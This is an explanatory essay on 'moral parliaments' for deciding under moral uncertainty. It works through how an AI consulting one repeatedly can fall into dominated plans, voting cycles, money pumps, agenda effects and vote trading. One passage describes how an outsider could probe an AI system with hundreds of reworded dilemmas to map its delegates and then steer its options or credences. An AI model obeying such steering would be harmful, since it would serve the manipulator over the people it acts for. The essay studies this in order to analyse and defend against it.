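# Manipulation, vote trading and instability when an AI uses a moral parliament over time

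## What is a moral parliament, and what changes when an AI uses one repeatedly?

A moral parliament is a rule for deciding what to do when one does not know which moral theory is correct. The decision-maker imagines an assembly where delegates represent the different theories, with more delegates for theories that seem more probable, and the delegates bargain and vote. Philosophers have mostly studied the rule one decision at a time. Some researchers now suggest that AI systems could use it. An AI system would apply the rule repeatedly, while opinions about ethics change and people with a stake in the verdicts watch.

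Moral uncertainty can remain even when a person knows all the facts. Someone may know exactly how pigs live and die on farms and still be unsure whether eating them is wrong. Philosophers describe this uncertainty with credences. A credence is the probability, between 0 and 1, that a person gives to a moral theory.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use a restaurant order as their example. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, and for her own welfare they rank in that order. She divides her credence among four views. On Human Welfare, only human welfare matters. On Vertebrate Welfare, pigs matter as well but clams hardly do. On Animal Welfare, all animals matter. No Pork is an absolute rule against eating pork. The views permit these dishes:

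| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | yes | no | no | no |
| Linguine with clams | no | yes | no | yes |
| Lentil curry | no | no | yes | yes |

The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, is to act on the theory with the highest credence. Kira's highest credence is in Human Welfare, so she orders the pie, even though she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that doing so is wrong. The result also depends on how one divides up theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who is 90 per cent sure of utilitarianism (the view that one should produce as much welfare as possible) and 10 per cent sure of egoism, but who splits the 90 per cent evenly among ten varieties of utilitarianism. Each variety then has only 9 per cent, so under the rule they would act on egoism.

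My Favourite Option avoids the counting problem because it picks the option most likely to be permissible. The linguine wins with 50 per cent, from Vertebrate Welfare and No Pork together. But this rule does not account for stakes, so a small loss of pleasure on one theory counts as much as the slaughter of a creature that matters on another.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) takes account of the stakes on each theory. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option, and MEC picks the option with the highest credence-weighted average. Kira's case doesn't include numbers, so the losses here are invented, each measured against the best dish on that theory. On Human Welfare, the loss is 1 for the linguine and 2 for the curry. On Vertebrate Welfare, it is 1 for the curry and 20 for the pie. On Animal Welfare, it is 20 for both the pie and the linguine, and on No Pork it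 is 50 for the pie. The expected losses are 18 for the pie, 2.4 for the linguine and 1.1 for the curry, so MEC picks the curry, as Newberry and Ord also expect. This result is sensitive to the numbers, since the linguine would beat the curry if its loss on Animal Welfare were below 7. MEC requires comparing units of wrongness across theories, and there is no generally accepted way to do that. It is also prone to fanaticism, in which a theory with a tiny credence decides the outcome because it posits enormous stakes.

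### Delegates, votes and a pretend lottery

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about joint work with Toby Ord, proposed the parliament as a way around some of these problems. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, the delegates bargain for support on various issues, and the decision-maker does what the parliament votes for. Bostrom called this an under-determined metaphor. He gave the example of a person with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in utilitarianism. The egoist delegates get their way on most issues, but the utilitarian delegates can trade influence on issues they care little about for influence on those they care about a great deal. The person ends up living selfishly while donating part of their income to research on existential risks.

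This would fail under ordinary majority voting, because ninety delegates out of a hundred would never need to bargain with the other ten. Bostrom therefore added what he called "an extra trick", which Newberry and Ord made central to their version. They start from proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Before the ballot, delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree on a compromise. Every vote changes the odds by the same amount, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain for a small group's votes.

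The delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins, because a real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost every delegate abhors. Newberry and Ord grant that members of a real parliament would notice the deception, at least over time. We can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know about it, but that doesn't settle whether simulated delegates inside an AI would stay ignorant.

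The device protects minorities only by encouraging bargains. Suppose the delegates split 51 to 49 between two options, with no compromise available. They expect the vote to be nearly a coin toss, but they have nothing to negotiate, so the 51 get everything.

Kira's dinner has a similar weakness. Newberry and Ord give her a hundred delegates, split 40, 30, 10 and 20, and judge it most plausible that they would settle on the curry, to which nobody strongly objects, though they say the case is too thin for a formal verdict. The forty Human Welfare delegates rank the curry last, so they would give up a 40 per cent chance of pie for the certainty of curry only if they got something in return, and the others have little to offer within one dinner. Without a general deal, the Animal Welfare delegates might still win over the No Pork delegates, who object to neither of the other dishes. The pie would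 then win by plurality, with 40 votes against 30 for the linguine and 30 for the curry, although sixty delegates oppose it. If those sixty had known that plurality would decide, they would have had good reason to unite behind one dish.

A bargain over many dinners is much easier to imagine. Newberry and Ord make the general point that when the parliament considers several decisions together, delegates can use their bargaining power on the ones where they think the stakes are highest.

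### Bargaining without a vote

Economists have a theory of bargaining that needs no ballot at all, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply it to moral theories. They use the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. Write uᵢ(a) for the choiceworthiness of option a on theory i, dᵢ for what theory i gets if the talks fail, and pᵢ for the credence in theory i. The solution is the option a that maximises

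(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

among the options that leave no theory worse off than failure would. In words, it is the product of everyone's gains from agreement, with the credences as exponents so that more probable theories pull harder.

For example, two theories may want opposite uses of a budget, and neither gets any of it unless they agree. If the first theory has credence p and receives a share x, the product is x^p × (1 − x)^(1 − p), which is largest when x equals p. A theory with 75 per cent credence therefore gets three quarters of the money.

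The rule also needs no exchange rate between theories. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by a thousand multiplies the product by a constant, which doesn't change the winner, so a theory gains no influence from being scored on a larger scale. Splitting a theory into identical copies makes no difference either, because x^α × x^β equals x^(α+β). The ten varieties of utilitarianism therefore cause no problem here as long as they agree about the options.

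The weak spot is d, the disagreement point. Human negotiators who fail to agree face some actual outcome, but there is no fact about what happens when utilitarianism and common-sense morality fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates: the worst available result for each theory, a lottery that selects each theory's favourite option with probability equal to the credence in that theory, or something fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. The choice affects bargaining power, since a theory that would lose little from a failure to agree can get better terms.

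In her slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves adopts the lottery and derives an awkward result. Suppose someone has 90 per cent credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than abstaining, and 10 per cent credence that it is seriously wrong. With only those two options, no deal can improve on the lottery for both sides, so under the rule the person should eat meat with 90 per cent probability. The seriousness of the possible wrong has no effect unless other issues are also being decided and the side opposed to eating meat has something to trade.

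*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) replaces the parliament with a market. Its Moral Marketplace Theory, which grew out of Plant's earlier essay *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), treats each moral theory as the owner of a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in it. Each owner may spend its share as it likes or sign contracts with other owners, and it signs only if it gains. If two theories favour unrelated charities and have nothing to offer each other, the donor splits the money in proportion to credence.

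Contracts matter when the theories would otherwise spend their money working against each other. In one of the paper's cases, Jane is equally divided between total utilitarianism, on which adding happy people to the world is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception, or bed nets against malaria. If each theory's half of the money goes to the cause it ranks first, the two gifts cancel out. Let f, c and m be the shares going to fertility, contraception and malaria. The scores are 10f − 10c + 3m for the utilitarian and −10f + 10c + 3m for the anti-natalist, and both equal 0 at the disagreement point, where f and c are each a half. The Nash product is therefore 9m² − 100(f − c)². It is largest when all the money goes to bed nets, which neither theory ranks first but both rank above the even split between fertility treatment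 and contraception.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use credences as the exponents in the formula. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave out the exponents and instead use credences to set what each theory owns at the start, and hence what it can fall back on.

Many decisions involve nothing divisible. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues hand out lottery tickets: each theory has a chance, equal to its credence, of dictating the choice, and the owners may make contracts before the draw. Their example is a flood that threatens giraffes in one mineshaft and canaries in another. One theory counts all the animals equally and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe, with credence evenly split. Blocking the giraffes' shaft scores 10 on both theories. Blocking the canaries' shaft scores 20 and 5. Leaving both open, so that some of each species survive, scores 16 and 8. A coin toss between the two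 favourites is worth 15 to the first theory and 7.5 to the second, so both agree to leave the shafts open. (The survivors the paper describes, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, would actually give 18 and 9, but the bargain comes out the same.)

If no contract is possible, the result of the draw stands, so a person with 10 per cent credence that they should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others would push him one time in ten. One of the three authors finds that plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore also offer a version that removes the randomness by choosing whichever option has the best chance of being drawn, much as Bostrom did with his imaginary lottery.

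### Proposals to put a parliament inside an AI

The first detailed proposal for handling moral uncertainty in machines, by Bogosian (2017), recommended maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) rather than a parliament, as *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) recounts. Bogosian's reasons also apply to a parliament. Engineers, policymakers and philosophers who disagree about ethics find it hard to cooperate on a machine built around one theory, and because opinion is so divided, any single theory is more likely than not to be wrong.

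Takeshita and colleagues built a small prototype of Bogosian's scheme. They trained three copies of a language model on example judgements labelled utilitarian, deontological (concerned with duties) and virtue-based, gave the three equal credence, and added up their normalised scores. The combined output correlated to some extent with common-sense morality. But the labels only loosely matched the theories. The examples came from crowdworkers without specialist training, and the utilitarian ones rated the well-being of the person in the sentence, although utilitarianism considers everyone affected. An AI parliament would face the same difficulty, because a delegate can only bargain for a theory as well as its model represents it.

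The section *Moral Uncertainty* in the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) suggests that AI systems could simulate a parliament of important moral views or stakeholders. It suggests that, compared with a system with hard-coded values, such a system could adapt as values change, would lean towards compromise over fanaticism, and would make its reasoning easier to inspect. An earlier paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), describes an "artificial conscience", a separate module that checks the actions an AI agent is considering and removes the unacceptable ones. A moral parliament might be used in such a module.

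*Automated Parliaments* gives a more detailed engineering design, in which each delegate consists of three models: an evaluator, a generator that produces answers in line with the delegate's outlook, and a modifier. One argument for the design is that it would cost far less than panels of human evaluators, so developers could run moral checks on more models and run them more often. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad also recommend a parliamentary approach to alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. Their argument starts from evolutionary debunking arguments, which use the evolutionary origins of our moral beliefs to cast doubt on those beliefs.

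Some recent work is similar to a moral parliament but not the same. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a language model to list the stakeholders and possible actions in a situation, simulate a negotiation for mutual benefit and treat the result as the moral answer. The bargainers are the people affected, and the prompt contains no credences in moral theories. In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), affected agents likewise give reasons for and against an action in a hypothetical negotiation. The work closest to a parliament in continual use is a reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) experiment by Ecoffet and Lehman, summarised in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* by Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025). Moral theories with different credences vote at every time step out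 of a limited budget.

None of this work documents a deployed AI system with an explicit moral parliament. The only working tool of that name is the Moral Parliament Tool from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and it advises donors rather than controlling an AI system. The organisation's *Metanormative Methods* explains that a user sets credences in several worldviews and then sees how their delegates would divide charitable funds, by voting or by bargaining. AI companies may have tried something similar and described it in their own technical documents, or nowhere, so the lack of examples in the research literature is only weak evidence that nobody has.

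A moral parliament is appealing as an interim rule that an AI can act on while the large questions of value stay open. Nobody has to pick the true theory before the system goes into use. Bostrom liked that it avoids the "dangerous and unstable extremism" of letting one's current favourite theory dictate everything, and that extremism would affect many people if the AI acted for them. The rule also looks easy to revise, because someone can change the number of delegates each theory gets when the moral arguments shift. But a rule that people mean to revise will run for a long time under changing weights, and the standard accounts of the parliament were not written with that in mind.

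### From one decision to many

Newberry and Ord take the options and the credences as given, and write that it is as if the parliament "manifests mid-session" whenever a hard choice arises. They explicitly leave it to later work to decide when to convene the parliament, how to set motions and when to repeal policies. A person who consults an imaginary parliament a few times a year can perhaps leave these questions open, but an AI system that consults one all day needs them answered.

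The AI's decisions are linked, because what it does now changes which options it has next. A vote that looks sensible on its own may therefore look foolish beside the votes that follow. Kolker and colleagues observe that most machine-ethics systems ignore this and pick whichever action looks best at the moment. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* has the same limitation, and acknowledges that judging one action at a time misses the cumulative moral effect of a sequence. The problem is worse for a parliament, because its delegates can trade votes across linked decisions. Kira's Human Welfare delegates might accept curry tonight in exchange for pie on Friday. They can make that trade only if somebody puts both dinners on the agenda together, so the verdict may depend on how the agenda is set. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds.

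The credences will also change over time. Suppose the utilitarians in Bostrom's example give up their votes this year in return for a large donation next year, and by then new arguments have cut them from ten delegates to two. Eight of the delegates who gave up their votes for the donation are gone. The egoists, now with ninety-eight seats, could vote the donation down, and losing the support of the two remaining utilitarians would hardly affect them. Bostrom's sketch has no courts or contracts, and a deal that extends over time needs something like them.

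If an AI simulates the delegates with any memory, they also acquire a history. In a single session, they can be ignorant of the voting rule and have no past promises to keep or break. After a thousand sessions, they know who honoured a bargain, and they could infer the rule from the record of how many votes each option received and which one the AI then took. This history could make cooperation easier, as it does among people who expect to meet again, but it could equally teach the delegates which threats work.

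A user, or a company or government with an interest in the result, can put the same dilemma to an AI system five hundred times, changing a word each time, to find the points at which its verdict flips. Nobody can do this to Kira to find when she switches from curry to clams. From the points at which the AI's verdict flips, a patient outsider could estimate how many delegates each theory has and which compromises they will accept. The outsider could then use that knowledge to choose the menu, or supply the arguments and data from which the system sets its credences.

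## Can a series of sensible votes add up to a plan that every theory rejects?

An AI system advises a city on three building projects: a reservoir, a road and a laboratory. It divides its credence equally among three moral theories. Each project scores +1 on two theories and −3 on the third, and the theory that gives the −3 is different for each project.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Vote |
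|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | −3 | +1 | +1 | passes 2 to 1 |
| Road | +1 | −3 | +1 | passes 2 to 1 |
| Laboratory | +1 | +1 | −3 | passes 2 to 1 |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 | |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

If the parliament votes on each project as it comes up, all three pass and every theory ends at −1. Rejecting all three would have left every theory at 0. The votes form a dominated sequence, which is a series of choices that every theory ranks below another series the agent could have followed. Showing this doesn't require comparing scores across theories, because each theory's own total is lower than it would have been if all three projects had been rejected.

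No delegate made a mistake. The ballot allowed only a yes or a no, so the Theory 1 delegates could not record that the reservoir mattered three times as much as the road. Actually deciding each project by a lottery in proportion to votes would only reduce the loss. Each project would go ahead with probability two thirds, so each theory's expected total would be −2/3 instead of −1. If the delegates could consider all three projects together, they would trade votes to stop them all.

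### A problem for almost any way of voting separately

The same thing can happen in ordinary elections. *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral* (Benoît and Kornhauser, 2009) describes three voters who fill the posts of sheriff, judge and fire chief, with two candidates for each post. Every winner gets two votes out of three, and every voter has backed two of the three winners. But each voter cares most about the post where their candidate lost, and all three would rather have the three losers in office.

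Changing the voting rule doesn't help much. Benoît and Kornhauser consider every rule that fills each post using only the voters' rankings of the candidates for that post. They assume that preferences are separable, so a voter who prefers one sheriff to another does so whoever becomes judge. (Without separability, a voter may have no fixed ranking of the candidates for a post.) They prove that with three or more posts, the only such rule that never elects a dominated team is a dictatorship, where one voter's favourites take every post. The same holds for two posts if at least one of them has three or more candidates. Other rules fail because the same post-by-post rankings fit many different rankings of whole teams, and separate ballots don't show which of these a voter holds.

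Majority voting on two yes-or-no questions is safe when the number of voters is odd. Any two majorities of the same electorate overlap, so at least one voter wins both votes and could not do better. *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting* (Özkal-Sanver and Sanver, 2003) shows that this is the only safe case for rules that treat all voters alike. A parliament treats theories unequally because they hold different numbers of seats, but Benoît and Kornhauser's theorem covers unequal voters too.

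The theorem shows that any such rule will fail for some set of preferences, but not how often an AI would encounter such preferences. It also assumes that nobody makes deals across posts. If one theory holds more than half the seats and the most votes win, that theory is already a dictator, so the parliament will never choose a dominated series, but it will also ignore every other theory.

When the voters are moral theories, dictatorship is My Favourite Theory, the rule that led Kira to the pork pie. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, argued that it prescribes consistent choices over time, while its main rivals either fall into cycles that leave the agent worse off or need a way to compare value across theories. Gustafsson later changed his mind, and his *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) describes a case where the rule leads to a dominated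 plan because the agent's favourite theory can change.

In his case, an agent is evenly divided between two theories and is about to read a paper with a new argument for one of them. The paper will raise the agent's credence in that theory to, say, 60 per cent (the example works for any rise below 25 percentage points). If the paper supports Theory 1, the agent will then choose between a one-sided option, worth 5 on Theory 1 and 1 on Theory 2, and a compromise worth 4 on both. If it supports Theory 2, the one-sided option is instead worth 1 on Theory 1 and 5 on Theory 2, and the compromise is unchanged.

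My Favourite Theory picks the one-sided option whichever way the paper goes. If Theory 1 is true, the paper has a 60 per cent chance of supporting it, so the plan's expected value on Theory 1 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. By symmetry, it is also 3.4 on Theory 2. The plan is dominated, because choosing the compromise whichever way the paper goes gives 4 on either theory. A parliament that waits for the paper and then draws lots in proportion to the new credences also follows a dominated plan, since its expected value is only 3.64.

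The case is a little odd because the paper's argument also determines which choice the agent faces, but Gustafsson gives a more complicated case without that feature. He also extends the objection to My Favourite Option and to several rules that rank or rescale the theories' verdicts. So an AI that learns about ethics over time can't avoid the problem by putting one theory in charge.

### Jenny's two choices

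Bargaining has the same problem as voting if the bargainers take one decision at a time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate their problem of small worlds with the example of Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism and a common-sense morality.

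On the utilitarian view, killing the one is slightly better than letting two die, and extinction risk is a much better cause than homelessness. On the common-sense view, killing is much worse than letting die, and helping the homeless is slightly better than the alternative. Suppose that getting its way is worth 1 to a theory on the issue it regards as minor and 10 on the issue it regards as major. These are the four possible combinations:

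| | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction-risk work | 11 | 0 |
| Let two die, fund extinction-risk work | 10 | 10 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | 1 | 1 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | 0 | 11 |

When the killing is decided on its own, let q be the probability that Jenny kills the one. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst result, the utilitarian gain is q and the common-sense gain is 10(1 − q). With equal credences, the Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of these gains, which is largest when q is one half, regardless of the factor of 10. The donation works out the same way, so Jenny tosses a coin for each choice, and the expected score on each theory is half of 11, or 5.5. There is a one in four chance that she kills someone and gives the money to the homeless, which scores 1 on both theories.

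If Jenny considers the two choices together, the obvious deal is to let the two die and fund the work on extinction risk, which gives both theories 10. With these numbers, the Nash solution selects this deal for any credence in utilitarianism between about 9 and 91 per cent. If she made the choices in separate sessions, the coin's probabilities would always match her credences, so with 80 per cent credence in utilitarianism, she would have an 80 per cent chance of killing the one.

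This happens because the Nash solution ignores the scale of each theory's scores, which is also why it needs no exchange rate between theories. In a single yes-or-no choice, ignoring scale means ignoring how much the choice matters. A theory's scores can show that an issue is high-stakes only by comparison with its scores on other issues, and a separate session leaves those out.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as a serious mark against the bargaining approach. Nobody can model every choice of a lifetime at once, so a usable rule has to give much the same answer when applied to a smaller part of the problem, and there is no privileged way to cut out the part. They call this requirement small-world consistency. Ordinary maximising of expected choiceworthiness meets it as long as all the theories agree that the issues are separable. If we treat Jenny's scores as being in common units,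 MEC tells her to let the two die and to fund extinction-risk work, whether she takes the choices singly or together. (Versions of MEC that rescale each theory's scores can have a small-worlds problem of their own.)

Considering choices in isolation seems to be a more serious problem for bargaining than for utilitarianism. A defender of bargaining might point out that utilitarians can't calculate all the consequences of their actions either, and few people think that refutes utilitarianism. But when choices are independent, a utilitarian who considers one in isolation is at least approximating the full answer. Jenny's choices are independent, and bargaining over them separately still gives a different result from bargaining over them jointly.

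### Cycles, money pumps and the order of votes

A parliament can also go round in circles. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect of their own proposal, inherited from voting theory, where it is known as the Condorcet paradox. Suppose that a foundation's AI system divides its credence equally among three theories, which rank three uses of a million dollars like this:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
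|---|---|---|---|
| Best | clinic | nature reserve | archive |
| Second | nature reserve | archive | clinic |
| Worst | archive | clinic | nature reserve |

The clinic beats the nature reserve with the votes of Theories 1 and 3. The nature reserve beats the archive with the votes of Theories 1 and 2. The archive beats the clinic with the votes of Theories 2 and 3. The parliament's preferences therefore form a loop, even though each theory's own ranking is consistent.

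Somebody who knows about the loop can use it to make money, in what philosophers call a money pump. The foundation has planned a clinic, and a contractor offers to change the plan to an archive for a fee of $10,000. If the delegates think a better project is worth more than the fee, two thirds of them accept. The contractor then offers to replace the archive with a nature reserve, and later the reserve with a clinic, for the same fee each time. Two thirds of the delegates accept each offer. The foundation is back to its clinic with $970,000 to spend on it, and every theory would have preferred the clinic with the full million.

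One reply is that a sensible agent would see what was going on and stop. William MacAskill and colleagues, who doubt that such pumps prove much, cite a version of this reply from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which agents can regulate their own choices. Gustafsson answers that very little reasoning backwards from the end is needed to defeat it. A variation on the contractor's scheme shows how foresight can be part of the trap.

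This time the contractor announces three offers in advance, and accepting any of them settles the matter. The foundation can first pay $10,000 to lock in the clinic. If it declines, it can switch to the nature reserve for free, and if it declines that too, it can switch to the archive for free. If it turns down all three, it keeps the clinic and the full million. The delegates reason backwards from the last offer, where the archive would beat the clinic. Declining the second offer would therefore lead to the archive, and the reserve would beat the archive. Declining the first offer would therefore lead to the reserve, and the clinic minus $10,000 beats the reserve. So the foundation pays $10,000 to keep the clinic it already had, though it could have kept it for free by declining all three offers.

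The votes on the city's three projects can also form a loop. Starting from no projects, the parliament votes 2 to 1 to add the reservoir, then 2 to 1 to add the road, then 2 to 1 to add the laboratory. If somebody then moves to cancel all three, the motion passes unanimously, and the parliament can start again with the reservoir. If an AI can reopen old decisions and its delegates look only at the motion in front of them, it could keep doing this until starting and cancelling projects had used up the budget.

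Forbidding the parliament to reopen a question would stop the loop, but then the order of votes decides the outcome. Suppose the foundation's system compares two projects, keeps the winner and compares it with the third:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| clinic or nature reserve | clinic | clinic or archive | archive |
| nature reserve or archive | nature reserve | nature reserve or clinic | clinic |
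| archive or clinic | archive | archive or nature reserve | nature reserve |

Whichever project joins the contest last wins it. In a real parliament, people fight over the agenda for this reason. In an AI system, the order might just be the one in which a planning program lists the options, and nobody may realise that it matters. A software update that sorts the list differently could change the verdict even if the credences and arguments stayed the same. A fixed order, such as alphabetical, would make the verdict repeatable but just as arbitrary. Voting on all three at once gives each project a third of the votes, so the tie-break decides.

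The outcome also depends on how the questions are divided. A motion to approve all three city projects or none fails unanimously, though each project passes on its own. *Voting on multiple issues* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2019) finds that when voters decide several issues by simple majority, redefining the issues well can leave the voters better off. For example, a parliament might vote on total spending and then on how to divide it, instead of voting on two budgets separately. Whoever designs an AI's agenda can use this to improve decisions, but it also gives them influence over outcomes that the credences were supposed to determine.

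### One vote on everything

Newberry and Ord present this as a dilemma about how many decisions to put before the parliament at once. If it votes on narrow decisions one at a time, it can follow a dominated sequence, because the number of delegates depends only on credence. A single session gives no way to tell whether a theory's delegates should give way now, when the theory has little at stake, in return for winning later, when it has a lot. Bundling more decisions reduces the problem, and putting a whole lifetime of choices into one vote removes it. But Newberry and Ord concede that such a vote would be intractable and would offer little or no practical guidance.

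They also think it is nearly impossible to avoid fanaticism without this defect. They cite Nick Beckstead's work on empirical uncertainty, which finds that every approach has one of three faults. It may be reckless, letting tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs dominate. It may be timid, ruling out the loss of even a minuscule amount of probability for a vastly larger payoff. Or its preferences may be inconsistent across choices, as the foundation's are. If the same holds for moral uncertainty, a cleverer voting procedure won't remove the difficulty, and designers can only choose which fault to accept.

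The number of options in the omnibus vote grows quickly. Thirty yes-or-no decisions can be combined in more than a billion ways. Chance makes the number grow much faster, because a plan has to cover what the agent will do in each situation that might arise. If an agent faces five yes-or-no decisions in a row, with one of two unpredictable events after each of the first four, there are 31 situations to plan for and over two billion possible plans.

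The parliament can avoid listing the plans if the decisions don't affect one another and each theory's total is the sum of its scores on the separate decisions. It then needs only those scores. For three theories and thirty yes-or-no decisions, that means ninety numbers, which a computer can use to search for a good bargain. Jenny's case meets both conditions, but the city's projects might not, because a road is worth less if filling the reservoir floods it.

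Newberry and Ord suggest convening the parliament when it seems intuitively appropriate, such as when the moral stakes are more than trivial and the options are fairly well defined. A person can apply this using their own judgment, but an engineer would have to write a test for when stakes are trivial, and the theories may disagree about it. The test would also let long series of small decisions bypass the parliament because each falls below the threshold, even if together they do considerable harm according to every theory.

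### Bundling whatever the agent can decide on now

Kaczmarek and colleagues think there is a principled way to set the size of the bundle. A rule for acting under moral uncertainty is meant to help someone decide what to do, so the options should be the plans the agent can decide on at that moment. This view, which they call decisionism, draws on work by the philosopher Brian Hedden. Jenny can decide now on any of her four combinations, so she should bargain over all four, and she ends up letting the two die and funding the work on extinction risk. She can't decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life, because no human has the cognitive capacity. (Kaczmarek and colleagues make an exception for people who know they are about to die.) The bundle therefore almost always covers much less than a lifetime of choices.

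This is a good answer to the objection that any choice of bundle is arbitrary. It also stops Jenny from splitting up her choices whenever that would suit her. If the city announces its three projects on the same morning, decisionism requires the AI to consider them together, and the AI avoids the dominated plan. But if the projects come up months apart and nobody foresaw the later ones, the AI will vote on them separately. Every theory then still ends at −1, even though the AI may have done nothing blameworthy.

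Being able to decide on a plan is also different from being able to compare it with the alternatives. A person can answer thirty yes-or-no questions by ticking thirty boxes. In that sense, she can decide on any one of a billion plans, but she can't compare them all. If decisionism puts all of them before the parliament, the vote becomes intractable again, even for human beings. If it admits only the plans she can actually compare, the verdict depends on which ones she thinks of first. Kaczmarek and colleagues deliberately leave open what it takes to be able to decide on something, so they could choose either option.

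The argument depends on human limits that an AI may not share. People don't differ enormously in how far ahead they can plan, so under decisionism two people with the same choices would usually evaluate the same bundle. An AI system's planning horizon depends on factors such as its memory and how much computation the operator will pay for. Suppose two versions of a system have identical credences and facts. The older version can consider only one of Jenny's choices at a time, so it decides by coin toss whether to kill somebody. The newer one considers both choices together and lets the two die. Since the operator can change the horizon, the arbitrary choice that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt objected to becomes a software setting.

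Defenders of decisionism could say that this is no stranger than a stronger chess player finding a different move, since better planners often make better choices. That seems right, and a longer horizon should generally mean fewer dominated sequences, but a long plan is only as good as its forecasts. Suppose Jenny must decide about the killing today, and the million dollars may or may not turn up next year. The utilitarian delegates could agree to let the two die in return for a guarantee that any money will go to extinction risk. Compared with tossing coins, they lose half a point today and gain five points if the money arrives, so the deal is worth it to them only if the chance of its arriving is above 10 per cent. A system that plans decades ahead would make many such trades, based on forecasts that nobody can check for years.

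The system's supervisors would also have a harder job. When decisions are voted on separately, supervisors can at least see a reason that concerns the decision at hand. If an AI does something today that looks wrong on most of its theories, because their delegates will get something in exchange in eight years, supervisors have to evaluate the whole plan to know whether today's step makes sense. If they stop the plan halfway, some delegates will have made concessions without getting the benefits they were promised.

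Copies of an AI push in the opposite direction, towards smaller bundles. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, each working on a different user's problem. Suppose that three copies with the same credences and delegates each handle one of the city's projects, and each approves its project 2 to 1. Each copy has followed decisionism, because its own project was the only thing it could decide on. But if the agent is the whole system rather than a single copy, it has adopted a plan that every theory rejects.

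With many copies, the losses also become more predictable. Suppose there are a thousand cases like Jenny's, and in each case one copy decides about the killing and another decides about the money. If the copies toss coins, about five hundred people are deliberately killed, half the money goes to each cause, and each theory's total comes to about 5,500. Joint decisions would have given each theory 10,000. Kaczmarek and colleagues have a version of their rule without coin tosses, where an even split makes both options permissible. That version could turn out worse, because identical copies are likely to break ties identically. If they all take the first option on the list, and the lists begin with killing the one and helping the homeless, each theory gets 1,000.

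The copies could avoid this without a central parliament if each one bargained over a policy for all of them to follow instead of over its own case. They would all have to define the policy the same way and have a reasonable idea of which cases the other copies were handling. A copy that sees only one user's conversation doesn't have that information unless somebody builds a way to share it.

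## When does trading votes across decisions help, and when does it do harm?

Jenny's two theories both do well when each loses on the choice that is minor by its own standards. In a parliament that votes, delegates can arrange this by trading votes, also called logrolling.

Suppose an AI system manages a large country estate and divides its credence equally among three moral theories. One proposal would build a bridge so that deer can cross a busy road. Another would compensate workers whom the estate cheated decades ago. On Theory 1, the bridge is worth +5 and the compensation −1, because the money could do more good elsewhere. On Theory 2, the compensation is worth +5 and the bridge −1. On Theory 3, both are a small waste, at −1 each. If the delegates vote according to their own theories, both proposals fail two to one.

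Theory 1's delegates now offer to vote for the compensation if Theory 2's delegates vote for the bridge. Each side gives up 1 and gains 5. Both proposals pass by two to one. Theories 1 and 2 end at +4, and Theory 3 ends at −2.

Theory 1's delegates compared the bridge with the compensation only by Theory 1's standards, so nobody had to decide whether deer matter more than cheated workers. Vote trading can therefore take account of stakes without a common scale. But a theory on which every decision is equally grave has no low-stakes votes to trade away, so its delegates gain little from trading.

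Plant gives an everyday example of vote trading. One friend eats only at vegan restaurants, and the other prefers meat but doesn't much mind. They eat vegan food, and the second friend picks the bar next time. Similarly, the representatives of a theory that strongly condemns factory farming might choose what to eat for dinner, and those of a utilitarian theory might get more hours of charity work in return.

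Under majority voting, such trades require conditions that Riker and Brams (1973) set out in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* and Miller summarises in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting*. The two traders must be on opposite sides of two motions, each winning on one and losing on the other, and each must care more about the one it is losing. Each must also hold a decisive vote on the motion it is winning, because otherwise giving the vote away changes nothing. Newberry and Ord's pretend lottery removes the need for decisive votes. Delegates who believe that every vote shifts the odds always have something to offer, so they should trade more often than members of an ordinary legislature.

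### Three good trades that leave everyone worse off

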